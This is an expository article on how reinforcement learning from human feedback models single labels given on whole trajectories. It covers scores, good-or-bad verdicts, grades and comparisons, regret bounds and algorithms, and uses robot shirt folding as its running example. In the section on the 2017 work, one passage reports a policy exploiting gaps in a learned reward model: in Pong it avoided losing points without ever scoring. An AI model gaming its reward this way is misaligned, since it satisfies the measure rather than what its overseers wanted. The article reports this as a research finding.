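# Modelling human feedback on whole trajectories in reinforcement learning from human feedback

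## Episodes, trajectories and the kinds of label people give

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal of how well it is doing. In the standard form, an engineer writes the formula for that signal in advance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with people's judgements of what the program did. Often a person watches a whole attempt at a task, or inspects only the result, and then gives the attempt a single label, either a score or a plain "good" or "bad". To learn from such a label, an algorithm needs a model of how the label depends on everything that happened during the attempt.

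### The setting

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with the example of a robot folding clothes, because it is unclear how to reward each movement but fairly easy to check the finished pile.

The state is the situation at one moment: how the shirt lies and where the grippers are. An action is one movement. The next state depends on the present state and the action, usually with some chance involved, since cloth slips. A policy is the rule by which the robot picks its actions. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. The trajectory τ is the full record of states and actions in one episode:

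τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H)

Most models assume that each pair of state and action has a hidden value, the step reward r(s, a). The sum of the step rewards over a trajectory is its return, R(τ). Suppose that folding a shirt takes four steps (grasp, flatten, fold, fold again) and that in one episode they are worth 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the return is 3. In a second episode the robot creases the shirt while flattening it, so the step rewards are 1, −1, 0 and 1, and the return is 1. The person giving feedback sees two folded shirts, one of them creased, but none of the step rewards.

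A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Many human judgements also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a judge may mark a robot down for having dropped a shirt on the floor, even though the shirt now looks the same as one that never fell. The current state then doesn't include the reason for the lower mark. An engineer can fix this by including the history in the state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

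The cloth and the policy can both behave randomly, so one policy produces many different trajectories. The policy's value, V(π), is the average over these trajectories of the quantity the learner is supposed to maximise. For now, that quantity can be the return.

### Four kinds of end label

An end label is any single piece of feedback on a whole trajectory after it has finished. The most informative kind is a score for the total:

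y = R(τ) + noise

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study this case in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. In their version, each step yields a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean r(s, a), and the learner sees the list of states and actions and the sum of the H rewards. For the two shirts above, the scores would vary around 3 and 1.

A verdict of "good" or "bad" has no room for degrees, so the usual model puts the degree into the probability. Chatterji and colleagues summarise the trajectory with a feature map φ, a known rule that turns τ into a list of d numbers (for a shirt, perhaps the number of wrinkles and the time taken). They weight those numbers by unknown weights w and pass the result through the logistic function σ:

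P(good) = σ(w·φ(τ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If φ counts how often each pair of state and action occurs, then w is the list of step rewards and w·φ(τ) is just the return. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, use this form. The logistic function turns any number into a probability:

| z | Chance of "good", σ(z) | Slope of σ at z |
|---|---|---|
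| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The well-folded shirt, with z = 3, passes about 95% of the time, and the creased one, with z = 1, passes 73% of the time. A learner relies on the slope of the curve to tell such cases apart. Du and colleagues point out that where the curve is flat, the labels are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, and good actions become hard to tell from bad ones. The judge rejects about one shirt in 56 at z = 4 and about one in 400 at z = 6, so two policies at these values can both receive a long run of approvals before their labels differ.

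Grades soften this. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, let the person choose a grade from 0 to K − 1 and give every grade i its own list of weights wᵢ:

P(grade i) = exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / [exp(w₀·φ(τ)) + … + exp(w_{K−1}·φ(τ))]

With K = 2, this reduces to σ((w₁ − w₀)·φ(τ)), the model for a binary verdict. Five grades can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per episode, compared with one bit for a verdict, but the model must learn K lists of weights. In the formula, a grade of 3 is no closer to a 4 than to a 0. The order of the grades matters only in the goal, which Elahi and colleagues define as maximising the expected grade. They also hold that grades are easy for people to give, but their experiments use simulated grid worlds and do not test this claim.

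A comparison covers two trajectories with one label. The standard model is that of Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952. Here the chance of preferring one trajectory is the logistic function of the difference in returns:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))

The flat shirt beats the creased one with probability σ(2), or 88%. This probability depends only on the difference between the two returns, so comparisons alone can never show whether either shirt is any good. For the same reason, comparisons can still distinguish shirts whose returns both fall on the flat part of the curve. Two shirts with returns of 6 and 4 would both pass a verdict almost every time, but a judge who sees them side by side still picks the better one 88% of the time.

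In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) consider comparisons easier to give than ratings, because a person rating a single episode has no reference point and must keep their scale consistent across episodes. They also note that each comparison conveys little information, and that two episodes are hard to compare when they start from different conditions.

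### Why people label outcomes

The most obvious reason to label whole trajectories is that scoring every step takes too much work. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes robot arms that take 50 commands a second and have 200 seconds to fold and stack a T-shirt or a pair of shorts, which allows 10,000 commands per garment. *ALOE* (2026), another study of robot learning, also allows 10,000 steps for folding a T-shirt, but its robot commits to 50 actions at a time, which leaves about 200 separate decisions. Most people would not put up with giving even 200 scores per shirt. Efroni and colleagues call scoring every state and action a Sisyphean task that a person may refuse. They add that asking for so many ratings can bias them, because website users who must rate each screen may lose patience and give the later ones lower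 marks.

Outcomes are also easier to judge than single actions. A trainer who sees the whole trajectory can evaluate its result directly, as the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) observes, whereas the value of one tug on a sleeve depends on what comes next. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly note that coarse labels give context that fine ones lack. Sometimes only the final outcomes of trajectories are observable, which is the setting *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (2024) starts from. For example, a warehouse log might list which parcels arrived broken but not how they were handled.

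### The credit assignment problem

When a label comes only at the end, the learner has to work out which steps led to it. This is the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. They describe it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. In their simplest example, only the first of several actions affects the result, but the reward still comes at the end, so the learner has to discover that the later actions made no difference.

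A noiseless total of 3 over four steps gives one equation in four unknowns, so the step rewards could be 1, 1, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 3. Efroni and colleagues note that one can always compute the total from the step rewards but cannot in general recover the step rewards from the total. Varied trajectories help. If two trajectories contain the same states and actions except at one step, the difference between their totals is the difference between their rewards at that step. With noise, or with verdicts in place of totals, the learner needs many such overlaps for the randomness to average out.

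In *ReCal-VLA*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold T-shirts using one success-or-failure label per episode. Their algorithm compares each outcome with the average of a group of four attempts. It then makes every movement in an above-average attempt more likely and every movement in a below-average one less likely, whether or not that movement affected the outcome. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the robot learns nothing from that group. When training used only real episodes, 160 of them raised the success rate from 58% to 86%. Each rate was measured over 50 test episodes, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gain, though it comes from a single training run. The labels also improved a skill that the robot had already partly learned from human demonstrations.

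Amin and colleagues use a fixed rule to convert the episode's label into a reward for each step. Each step earns −1, a successful ending adds nothing, and a failed ending adds a large penalty. At any point in a successful episode, the remaining return is therefore minus the number of steps left. The rule doesn't distinguish good movements from bad ones, so a second neural network learns from many episodes to predict the remaining return from the camera images. Where its prediction drops, the robot has probably made a mistake. The full method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks. Human operators also corrected the robot during some episodes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the end labels alone.

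A third approach is to add structure by hand. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes the entry that placed first among 62 teams in the online round of a garment-folding contest, breaks success into checkpoints for each type of garment and withdraws all the reward if the episode fails. The return stays binary, but the checkpoints give the learner some indication of where progress occurred. This works when someone can specify in advance what progress looks like, which is feasible for folding a shirt, but for many other tasks people use end labels to avoid having to do so.

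### Learning regret and sample complexity

Theorists measure learners from end labels in two ways. Learning regret adds up the value lost, over all episodes so far, by not having played the best policy π⋆. If the learner plays policy πₜ in episode t, then after N episodes

learning regret = [V(π⋆) − V(π₁)] + … + [V(π⋆) − V(π_N)]

If regret keeps growing in proportion to N, the learner's average loss per episode is not shrinking. The usual aim is for regret to grow like √N. A learner whose regret is 20√N has lost 200 after 100 episodes (2 per episode) and 2,000 after 10,000 episodes (0.2 per episode).

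Sample complexity is the number of episodes needed to find a good policy, regardless of the losses along the way. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the smallest number of episodes N after which the learner's final policy has a value within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ.

A bound on regret gives a rough bound on sample complexity. If the regret over N episodes is c√N, a policy picked at random from the N that the learner played has an expected shortfall of c/√N, which falls to ε once N reaches (c/ε)². Halving the tolerated error therefore takes four times as many episodes. A bound on sample complexity does not give a bound on regret, because a learner can perform very badly in many episodes before it reaches an excellent final policy.

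Kausik and colleagues recommend measuring regret for systems already in use, where real users experience the bad episodes, and sample complexity where a model trained earlier on human labels replaces the person. When users compare two trajectories, Kausik and colleagues average the shortfall of the two policies, so that a learner cannot do well by always pairing a good option with a poor one.

### Reward models and policies: the approach of 2017

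According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought it into deep learning. It used segments, which are stretches of consecutive steps within a trajectory, instead of whole episodes. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and said which they preferred, typically in three to five seconds. A neural network, the reward model, learned to assign a reward to each step so that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the total reward of each clip, matched people's answers. The paper adjusted the formula to include a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a policy to maximise the predicted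 reward, while people compared new clips of the policy's behaviour.

In simulated robotics, training on a reward model learned from 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people gave them more consistently. They also found that comparisons had to be collected throughout training. When all the labels came from the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

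A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added recordings of human play to the comparisons. Learned reward models have since become common in robotics. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys such systems, including one trained on comparisons of trajectories. *ARM* (2026) reports 99.4% success at folding towels with a policy trained on a learned reward model.

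## Scores that add up the steps: the linear reward model

The simplest model of an end label is a score equal to the return plus noise. Efroni and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for learning from such scores, and most later work on the model builds on their method.

### Regression on visit counts

Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions, so that there are SA pairs of state and action. With visit counts as the features φ(τ) and the step rewards as the weights w, the label is

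y = w·φ(τ) + noise

This is an ordinary linear regression with SA unknown coefficients and one observation per episode. The noise comes from the random step rewards, which Efroni and colleagues assume are independent. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total over H steps has a standard deviation of at most √H/2. For an episode of 100 steps, that is at most 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

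After n episodes, the estimate ŵ is the list of rewards that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·φ(τᵢ))² + λ|w|²

The penalty λ|w|² favours small rewards and guarantees a single answer even when many lists fit the scores equally well. The solution is

ŵ = M⁻¹ Σᵢ φ(τᵢ)yᵢ, where M = λI + Σᵢ φ(τᵢ)φ(τᵢ)ᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. The matrix M sums up which combinations of pairs have occurred so far, and it determines how far the learner can trust each prediction.

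### What totals can and cannot identify

Take three state-action pairs x, y and z with hidden rewards 1, 0 and 2, and suppose that episodes last three steps and the scores have no noise. The trajectories xxy, xzz and yyz score 2, 5 and 2. Writing x, y and z for the unknown rewards as well, this gives three equations:

2x + y = 2
x + 2z = 5
2y + z = 2

They have only one solution, which is 1, 0, 2. The learner has recovered every step reward without seeing any of them.

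Now suppose that the three trajectories are xxy, xyz and yzz, with scores 2, 3 and 4. There are again three equations, but the visit counts of the first and third trajectories add up to exactly twice those of the second, so one equation is redundant. Every list of the form

(1 + t, −2t, 2 + t)

fits all three scores perfectly, whatever the number t. The predicted score for the unseen trajectory xzz is 5 + 3t, which could be anything. Knowing that all rewards lie between 0 and 2 restricts t to the range from −1 to 0, but this still allows any prediction from 2 to 5. With a very small λ, the penalty selects t = −½, so the estimated rewards are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The prediction for xzz is then 3.5 instead of 5, and y wrongly looks better than x.

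This second set of data is still enough to answer some questions. Changing t alters the score of a three-step trajectory by 3t(1 − n), where n is the number of times y occurs. The data therefore fix the score of every trajectory that contains y exactly once. They also show that zzz beats xzz by one point, because neither contains y and the unknown 3t cancels. They can't show whether leaving y out is a good idea. Repeating the same three trajectories a thousand times would not help, but one trajectory with no y, or with two or three, would determine t. A learner can collect such a trajectory if it chooses its own episodes, but not if it is restricted to recorded ones.

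Other gaps are harmless because they don't change the ranking of policies. If every episode begins with the same grasp and ends with the same release, the totals determine only the sum of those two rewards, but every policy collects both. Similarly, if rewards may differ by step number, adding 1 to every reward at step one and subtracting 1 from every reward at step two leaves every total unchanged.

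All of this depends on seeing which states and actions produced each score. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) study a learner that sees only the total. They prove that, with A actions and H steps per episode, its worst-case regret over N episodes must grow like A^(H/2)·√N, even with only two states per step. With 5 actions and 20 steps, A^(H/2) is about 10 million.

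### The confidence region and the optimistic algorithm

Efroni and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ/10, the true rewards satisfy the following after every episode:

(w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ β², where β = √(¼·SAH·log(10(1 + nH²/λ)/δ)) + √(λSA)

The vector w lies in an ellipsoid around ŵ that is narrow in directions the data cover well and wide in the others. The prediction for any list of visit counts φ is therefore off by at most β times the width of φ, √(φᵀM⁻¹φ).

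In the second example, let λ = 3 and suppose each of the three trajectories has occurred a thousand times. The width is 0.018 for xyz, 0.71 for xzz and 1.41 for yyy.

If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can compute φ(π), the average visit counts under any policy π, and the policy's value is w·φ(π). Choosing a policy then amounts to choosing a vector and receiving a noisy weighted sum of its entries, which theorists call a linear bandit problem. Efroni and colleagues adapt a standard algorithm for it that is optimistic about whatever is uncertain. In each episode, the learner plays the policy with the largest value of

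ŵ·φ(π) + β × (width of φ(π))

In the example, this policy is yyy. Its predicted score is 3, compared with 4.5 for zzz, but β is at least 3 and yyy has twice the width of zzz. When the learner tries yyy, the score is 0. This single result raises the prediction for xzz from 3.5 to 4.5, even though the learner has never tried xzz.

The regret bound also follows from β and the width. An optimistic learner loses at most 2β times the width in any episode. The widths cannot stay large, because each episode whose φ has a large width enlarges M in that direction. With λ = H, the widths over N episodes add up to roughly √(SAHN), and β is roughly √(SAH). Multiplying them gives a regret of about SAH√N, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

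The drawback is that the best policy is hard to compute. Planning normally uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state. This requires a value for each step, but the width depends on the whole trajectory. For example, two visits to z are informative after x but not after y. Finding the best policy means maximising a convex function, which is NP-hard in general.

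### Thompson sampling and unknown transitions

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, replaces the width with random noise. The learner draws a list of rewards from a normal distribution centred on ŵ, with a covariance proportional to M⁻¹, and plays the best policy for that list. Since the draw assigns an ordinary reward to each step, dynamic programming works again. In the example, the draws differ mainly in t. Some make x and z look good and y look bad, and others do the reverse, so the learner tries both kinds of trajectory. Planning is easier, but the regret bound has an extra factor of √(SA).

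When the transition probabilities are also unknown, Efroni and colleagues combine the two ideas. The learner estimates the probabilities from observed frequencies and adds a bonus of about H/√n(s, a) to the sampled reward of each state-action pair, where n(s, a) is the number of visits to that pair. Optimism adds no computational difficulty here because the learner observes every transition separately and can attach the bonus to single steps. The regression uses the actual visit counts rather than the expected ones, so errors in the estimated transitions do not distort the estimated rewards.

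The table gives the bounds for all three algorithms and an example with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps. In this example, a learner can lose at most 20 points per episode, so a bound is informative only once it falls below 20N. The last column shows when this happens, ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

| Algorithm | Transitions | Regret bound | Factor before √N | Episodes until the bound says something |
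|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | known | SAH√N | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Thompson sampling | known | (SA)^(3/2)·H√N | 7,100 | 125,000 |
| Combination | unknown | S²A^(3/2)·H^(3/2)·√N | 100,000 | 25 million |

25 million episodes is far too many for people to score. The bounds cover the worst case, though, and a learner may do far better on a typical problem. They are therefore more useful for showing how difficulty grows with S, A and H than for predicting how many labels a project needs.

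Each episode of the combined algorithm takes on the order of (SA)³ + S²A(H + A) operations, mostly to generate the noise. Efroni and colleagues therefore describe a variant that updates M only when its determinant has grown by a fixed factor. The number of updates then grows logarithmically with N, and the leading term of the regret bound stays the same.

### Sharper bounds for the same model

Du and colleagues mainly study feedback on several segments per episode, but they also improve the result for a single score. Their algorithm starts by planning its exploration with E-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments. It looks for the mix of policies that makes the least-explored direction of M as well explored as possible. The amount of information in that direction is the smallest eigenvalue of Σᵢ φ(τᵢ)φ(τᵢ)ᵀ. This eigenvalue is 3 for the first set of trajectories above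 (xxy, xzz, yyz) and 0 for the second (xxy, xyz, yzz), so the first set is better by this criterion.

After this phase no policy has a width above 1, whereas the analysis of Efroni and colleagues allows widths up to √H. With known transitions, this lowers the regret bound from SAH√N to SA√(HN), an improvement by a factor of √H, or 10 for episodes of 100 steps. Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than √(SAHN), so the dependence on H is the best possible, though a gap of √(SA) remains. The initial phase adds a term to the bound that does not depend on N but grows with the fifth power of H and with the difficulty of reaching the least accessible pairs. The method also assumes that some mix of policies explores every direction, which rules out the harmless gaps described above. It is too slow for anything but small problems, and its experiments use 3 states and 5 actions.

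*Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for unknown transitions whose regret is √(SAH³N) once N is large enough. In the illustration above, this lowers the factor before √N from 100,000 to about 630. If transitions may vary with the step number, no learner can beat this rate, even when it sees the reward for every step. In the long run, then, seeing only totals adds almost nothing to worst-case regret, provided that the scores are sums with independent noise.

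### From visit counts to general features

Visit counts work only if states recur. A robot that sees the world through a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so its trajectories share no state-action pairs and a regression on counts doesn't generalize to new trajectories. We can instead describe each step by d numbers, such as how far the cloth moved or whether the gripper was closed, and add these up over the trajectory. The resulting features are sum-decomposable. The formulas for ŵ and M stay the same, with d coefficients instead of SA. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* that, with these features and known transitions, the best possible regret is of order d√(HN), up to logarithms.

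The right features can make up for missing data. Suppose a single feature has the value 1 for x, 0 for y and 2 for z. The trajectory xxy has a feature total of 2 and a score of 2, so the feature's weight must be 1, and the learner correctly predicts a score of 5 for xzz. If the feature instead has the value 1 for both x and z, the trajectories xxy, xyz and yzz all have a feature total of 2. Their scores of 2, 3 and 4 lead to a weight of 1.5, so the learner predicts 4.5 for xzz instead of 5. More scores would not help it distinguish x from z, because the feature has the same value for both.

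In *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to unknown transitions, assuming that the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. They allow different weights at each step, so they join the features of the H steps into one list of dH numbers instead of adding them up. Their algorithm draws several noisy lists of rewards, plans for each one and follows the plan with the highest predicted value. A single draw overestimates the best achievable value only some of the time, but among roughly log(N/δ) draws at least one almost certainly does, so the learner is reliably optimistic. The regret is about √(d⁵H⁷N) and doesn't depend on the number of states, whereas it would if they treated the problem as a linear bandit over policies.

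Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) drop the linearity assumption and need only function classes that can represent the rewards and values. They find a policy within ε of the best after about C·H³/ε² episodes, where C measures how well a single dataset could cover everything the various policies visit.

Features of a whole trajectory need not be sums over its steps. The trajectories xxy and yxx have the same visit counts, so the sum model must give them the same score, but a feature such as "y came last" can separate them. Fitting the regression is no harder with such features, but planning is. The best next action may depend on earlier steps, so a memoryless policy may no longer be enough.

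### When the step rewards change between episodes

Regression also assumes that w stays the same from one episode to the next. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) removes this assumption. An adversary chooses a separate list of step losses for every episode before learning begins, and the learner sees only its trajectory and the total loss. This could describe a judge whose standards drift over time, but not one who reacts to what the robot does. Regret here compares the learner with the single policy that would have been best over all the episodes.

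Because there is no fixed w to estimate, the learner adjusts its expected visit counts a little after each episode. It has only estimates of the transition probabilities, so the counts it gets differ from the ones it aims for. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm tolerates this distortion. Its regret grows like √N, but the other factors in the bound are very large. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) put them at H⁵S⁶A^(5/2) and reduce them to H³S√A in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*. With S = 10 states, A = 5 actions and H = 20 steps, this makes the bound a billion times smaller.

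Lancewicki and Mansour's method compares actions without estimating step rewards. To compare the actions available in a state at step h, a learner would normally use the loss from step h onwards, which can't be calculated from the total alone. Their method instead uses the average loss of the whole episode, given that the learner reached that state at step h and took that action. This average includes the loss before step h. But an action cannot change the past, and a memoryless policy picks it without reference to the past, so the earlier loss is on average the same for every action and cancels out in the comparison. Suppose a robot finds a crumpled shirt at step two, and its episodes average a score of 3 when it then pulls slowly and 1 when it pulls fast. Pulling slowly adds two more points on average than pulling fast, regardless of how much the grasp at step one contributed.

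The algorithm shifts probability towards actions with lower average loss and adds a bonus for states it rarely reaches. The same cancellation lets robots learn from rules that credit every movement in an episode with the episode's final outcome. The credit is wrong for many individual movements, but the errors average out over enough episodes.

With known transitions, the regret of this method is about H²√(SAN) when SA is at least H². Lancewicki and Mansour prove that no algorithm can do better. A learner that sees each step's loss can achieve H√(SAN), so against an adversary, regret is larger by a factor of H when the learner sees only totals. One difference from the random case is that an adversary can raise or lower all H losses together, whereas independent noise moves a total by about √H.

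Two later papers refine these results. The algorithm in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) achieves regret of order √N against an adversary and only log N when the losses are random, without knowing in advance which case applies. For unknown transitions, *Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization* (Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bound for totals that grows with √S instead of S. Its algorithm keeps each state's action probabilities fixed for a block of episodes and averages the results over the actual visits to that state, so it doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities. The bound grows slightly faster with H, but it is better than Lancewicki and Mansour's when the number of states per step exceeds about √H.

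### What the model assumes about the judge

The sum model assumes that the judge values each step independently of the others. A second crease must lower the score as much as the first, and a mistake must lower it by the same amount whether or not the robot later corrects it. Experiments on how people judge sequences, described in a later section, are evidence against this assumption.

The linear model also assumes that the judge gives all steps equal weight. Models with separate rewards for each step number, such as those of Cassel and colleagues and of Lancewicki and Mansour, can relax this assumption. If a judge counts the last step double, a movement worth 1 has a reward of 2 at that step. Using separate rewards multiplies the number of unknowns by H, and the learner maximises the judge's weighted total rather than the plain sum.

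Finally, the model assumes that the judge adds without error. Random errors that average out to zero only slow learning. If the rewards contribute a standard deviation of 5 points to a score and the judge's errors contribute another 10, the variance of the score rises from 25 to 125, and the learner needs about five times as many episodes for the same precision. A judge who always scores 6 points too high does no harm when all episodes have the same length, because the regression spreads the 6 points evenly over the steps and the ranking of policies stays the same.

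Errors that depend on the trajectory are worse. Suppose the judge in the first example never gives more than 4 points, so that xxy, xzz and yyz score 2, 4 and 2. The equations still have exactly one solution, but the rewards for x, y and z are now about 0.89, 0.22 and 1.56 instead of 1, 0 and 2. An error in one score has changed all three rewards, and the learner cannot detect it because the wrong rewards fit the scores perfectly.

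## Good or bad: the logistic model of a verdict on a trajectory

A verdict carries much less information than a score. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a learner could still keep its regret low if the label depended on the total through a nonlinear function, such as the logistic curve. Chatterji and colleagues solved this for the logistic curve, and their algorithm doesn't require the judge's opinion to be a sum of step rewards.

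### The model and its two feature maps

In the logistic model, the chance of a "good" is σ(w·φ(τ)), and a policy's value is the average of this chance over its trajectories. Regret therefore measures lost approvals and grows by at most 1 per episode. Chatterji and colleagues also assume that φ(τ) has length at most 1 and that w has length at most B, a number the learner knows in advance. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. These limits keep z = w·φ(τ) between −B and B.

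They give two examples of feature maps. The direct map has one entry for every combination of state, action and step number. The entry is 1 if the trajectory contains that state and action at that step, and 0 otherwise. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, the feature vector has 1,000 entries, and 20 of them are 1 for any trajectory. The vector's Euclidean length is therefore √20. To keep it within the limit of 1, we must divide the features by √20 and multiply the weights by √20, which increases B.

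The reduced map can summarise a trajectory as any shorter list of d numbers. For a folded shirt, the list might contain the number of wrinkles, the time taken and whether the shirt ever touched the floor. The last depends on the history, so the verdict need not be Markovian.

### The algorithm

Before each episode, the learner fits the weights to all verdicts so far by regularised logistic regression. With yᵢ = 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", it chooses the ŵ that minimises

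−Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(w·φ(τᵢ)) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(w·φ(τᵢ)))] + ½|w|²

A "good" verdict to which the model assigned a probability of 95% adds only 0.05 to this sum, while one to which it assigned 5% adds 3. The solution has no explicit formula, but the function is convex, so a numerical search finds its only minimum. The penalty ½|w|² matters most early on, when there are few verdicts. If all of them are "good", increasing the weights indefinitely can keep improving the fit, and only the penalty keeps ŵ finite.

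The learner then works out how far to trust its predictions. As in the linear model, a matrix records which combinations of features it has seen:

M = κI + Σᵢ φ(τᵢ)φ(τᵢ)ᵀ

With high probability, the following holds for every trajectory at once:

|σ(w·φ) − σ(ŵ·φ)| ≤ √κ · β · √(φᵀM⁻¹φ)

The last factor is the width from the linear model. The constant κ depends on how flat the logistic curve can get, and β is of order d³ + B^(3/2), up to logarithms. Chatterji and colleagues adapted this inequality from work by Yoan Russac and colleagues on a simpler problem without states. Earlier versions applied only to an estimate that was hard to compute.

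To account for uncertain transitions, the learner again adds a bonus to each state-action pair. The bonus is about 4√(L/n(s, a)) and at most 2, where n(s, a) is the number of visits to the pair and L is proportional to H + S, up to logarithms. L includes H because verdicts are on whole trajectories, so the value of arriving in a state depends on how the robot got there, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning. The error bound therefore has to hold for up to (SA)^H different histories, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to H.

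Finally, the learner plays the policy with the highest average, under the estimated transitions, of

min{σ(ŵ·φ(τ)) + √κ · β · √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), 1} + the bonuses along τ

### The regret bound

Chatterji and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, the regret over N episodes is at most

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)·(d³ + B^(3/2))]·√N + (H + S)HSA

The table shows the source of each term and its size for 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, 5 features and B = 4.

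| Term | What it pays for | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H√((H + S)SA)·√N | learning the transition probabilities | 775·√N |
| H²·√N | chance differences between a policy's average bonus and the bonuses on its actual trajectories | 400·√N |
| √(κd)·(d³ + B^(3/2))·√N | learning the weights from verdicts | 2,240·√N |
| (H + S)HSA | early visits to pairs the learner barely knows | 30,000 |

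The three factors before √N add up to about 3,400, so the bound falls below the maximum possible loss of N only after about 12 million episodes. Most of the 3,400 comes from learning the weights, and that factor grows very quickly with the number of features, d. With the direct map, d is 1,000 and the factor for the weights alone is about 240 billion, even if B stays at 4. The bound is therefore useful only when the learner has a short list of features.

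Kausik and colleagues later lowered the bound for this setting to about (S√(HA) + d)·√N, which reduces the factor in the example from 3,400 to about 105. They treat the limits on the curve's steepness as constants and omit them from the formula, so the bound may still depend on κ.

### The flat ends of the curve

The constant κ is the largest value that 1/slope can take on the logistic curve, given what the learner knows. The slope at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so

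1/slope = exp(z) + 2 + exp(−z)

Since z can be as large as B, κ is exp(B) + 2 + exp(−B), which is about 57 for B = 4 and about 3,000 for B = 8. Liu and colleagues use this exact expression. Chatterji and colleagues give exp(B) as an upper limit, which is slightly too low but grows at the same rate.

Verdicts that are nearly always the same carry little information, so a learner needs more of them to estimate z when z is far from 0. For a standard error of 0.5 on one kind of trajectory, it needs about 16 verdicts if z is 0, about 230 if z is 4 and about 1,600 if z is 6.

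This does little harm at the upper end. Moving from z = 4 to z = 6 raises the approval rate only from 98.2% to 99.8%, so a learner that can't distinguish them loses very little. It does much more harm at the lower end, where a beginner at z = −6 receives a "good" verdict about once in 400 episodes. Until then it has almost no indication of what to change, although it has nearly everything to gain. The bound doesn't distinguish between these cases because it applies the smallest possible slope everywhere.

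Du and colleagues prove that an exponential factor is unavoidable in their version of the binary model. They point out that their formulation differs from that of Chatterji and colleagues, so the two sets of bounds aren't directly comparable.

The limit B can also make κ much larger than the largest value of 1/slope that can occur. Suppose each of the 1,000 weights in the direct map is either 0.1 or −0.1. Twenty of them apply to any trajectory, so z always lies between −2 and 2, where 1/slope is at most 9.5. But the list of weights has a length of 3.2, or 14.1 after rescaling by √20. A learner given only this length must allow for z = 14.1, so κ is about 1.4 million. A learner given the limit on each weight could use a far smaller constant.

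### Finding the optimistic policy

The regret bound assumes that the learner can find the optimistic policy, which may be impossible in practice. As in the linear model, the width depends on the whole trajectory, and the example has about 10³⁴ possible trajectories. The logistic curve adds another dependence on history, which the next section discusses. Chatterji and colleagues offer an efficient method only for features that meet two further conditions.

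The features must be sum-decomposable, so that z builds up step by step. A robot halfway through an episode then needs only its current state and its running total. The width has to build up in the same way, so the learner replaces it with the sum of the widths of the individual steps. This sum is never smaller than the original width, so the learner remains optimistic, but it can be much larger. If every episode includes a grasp and a release, for example, the learner adds a large bonus for each, even though it has already learned their combined weight.

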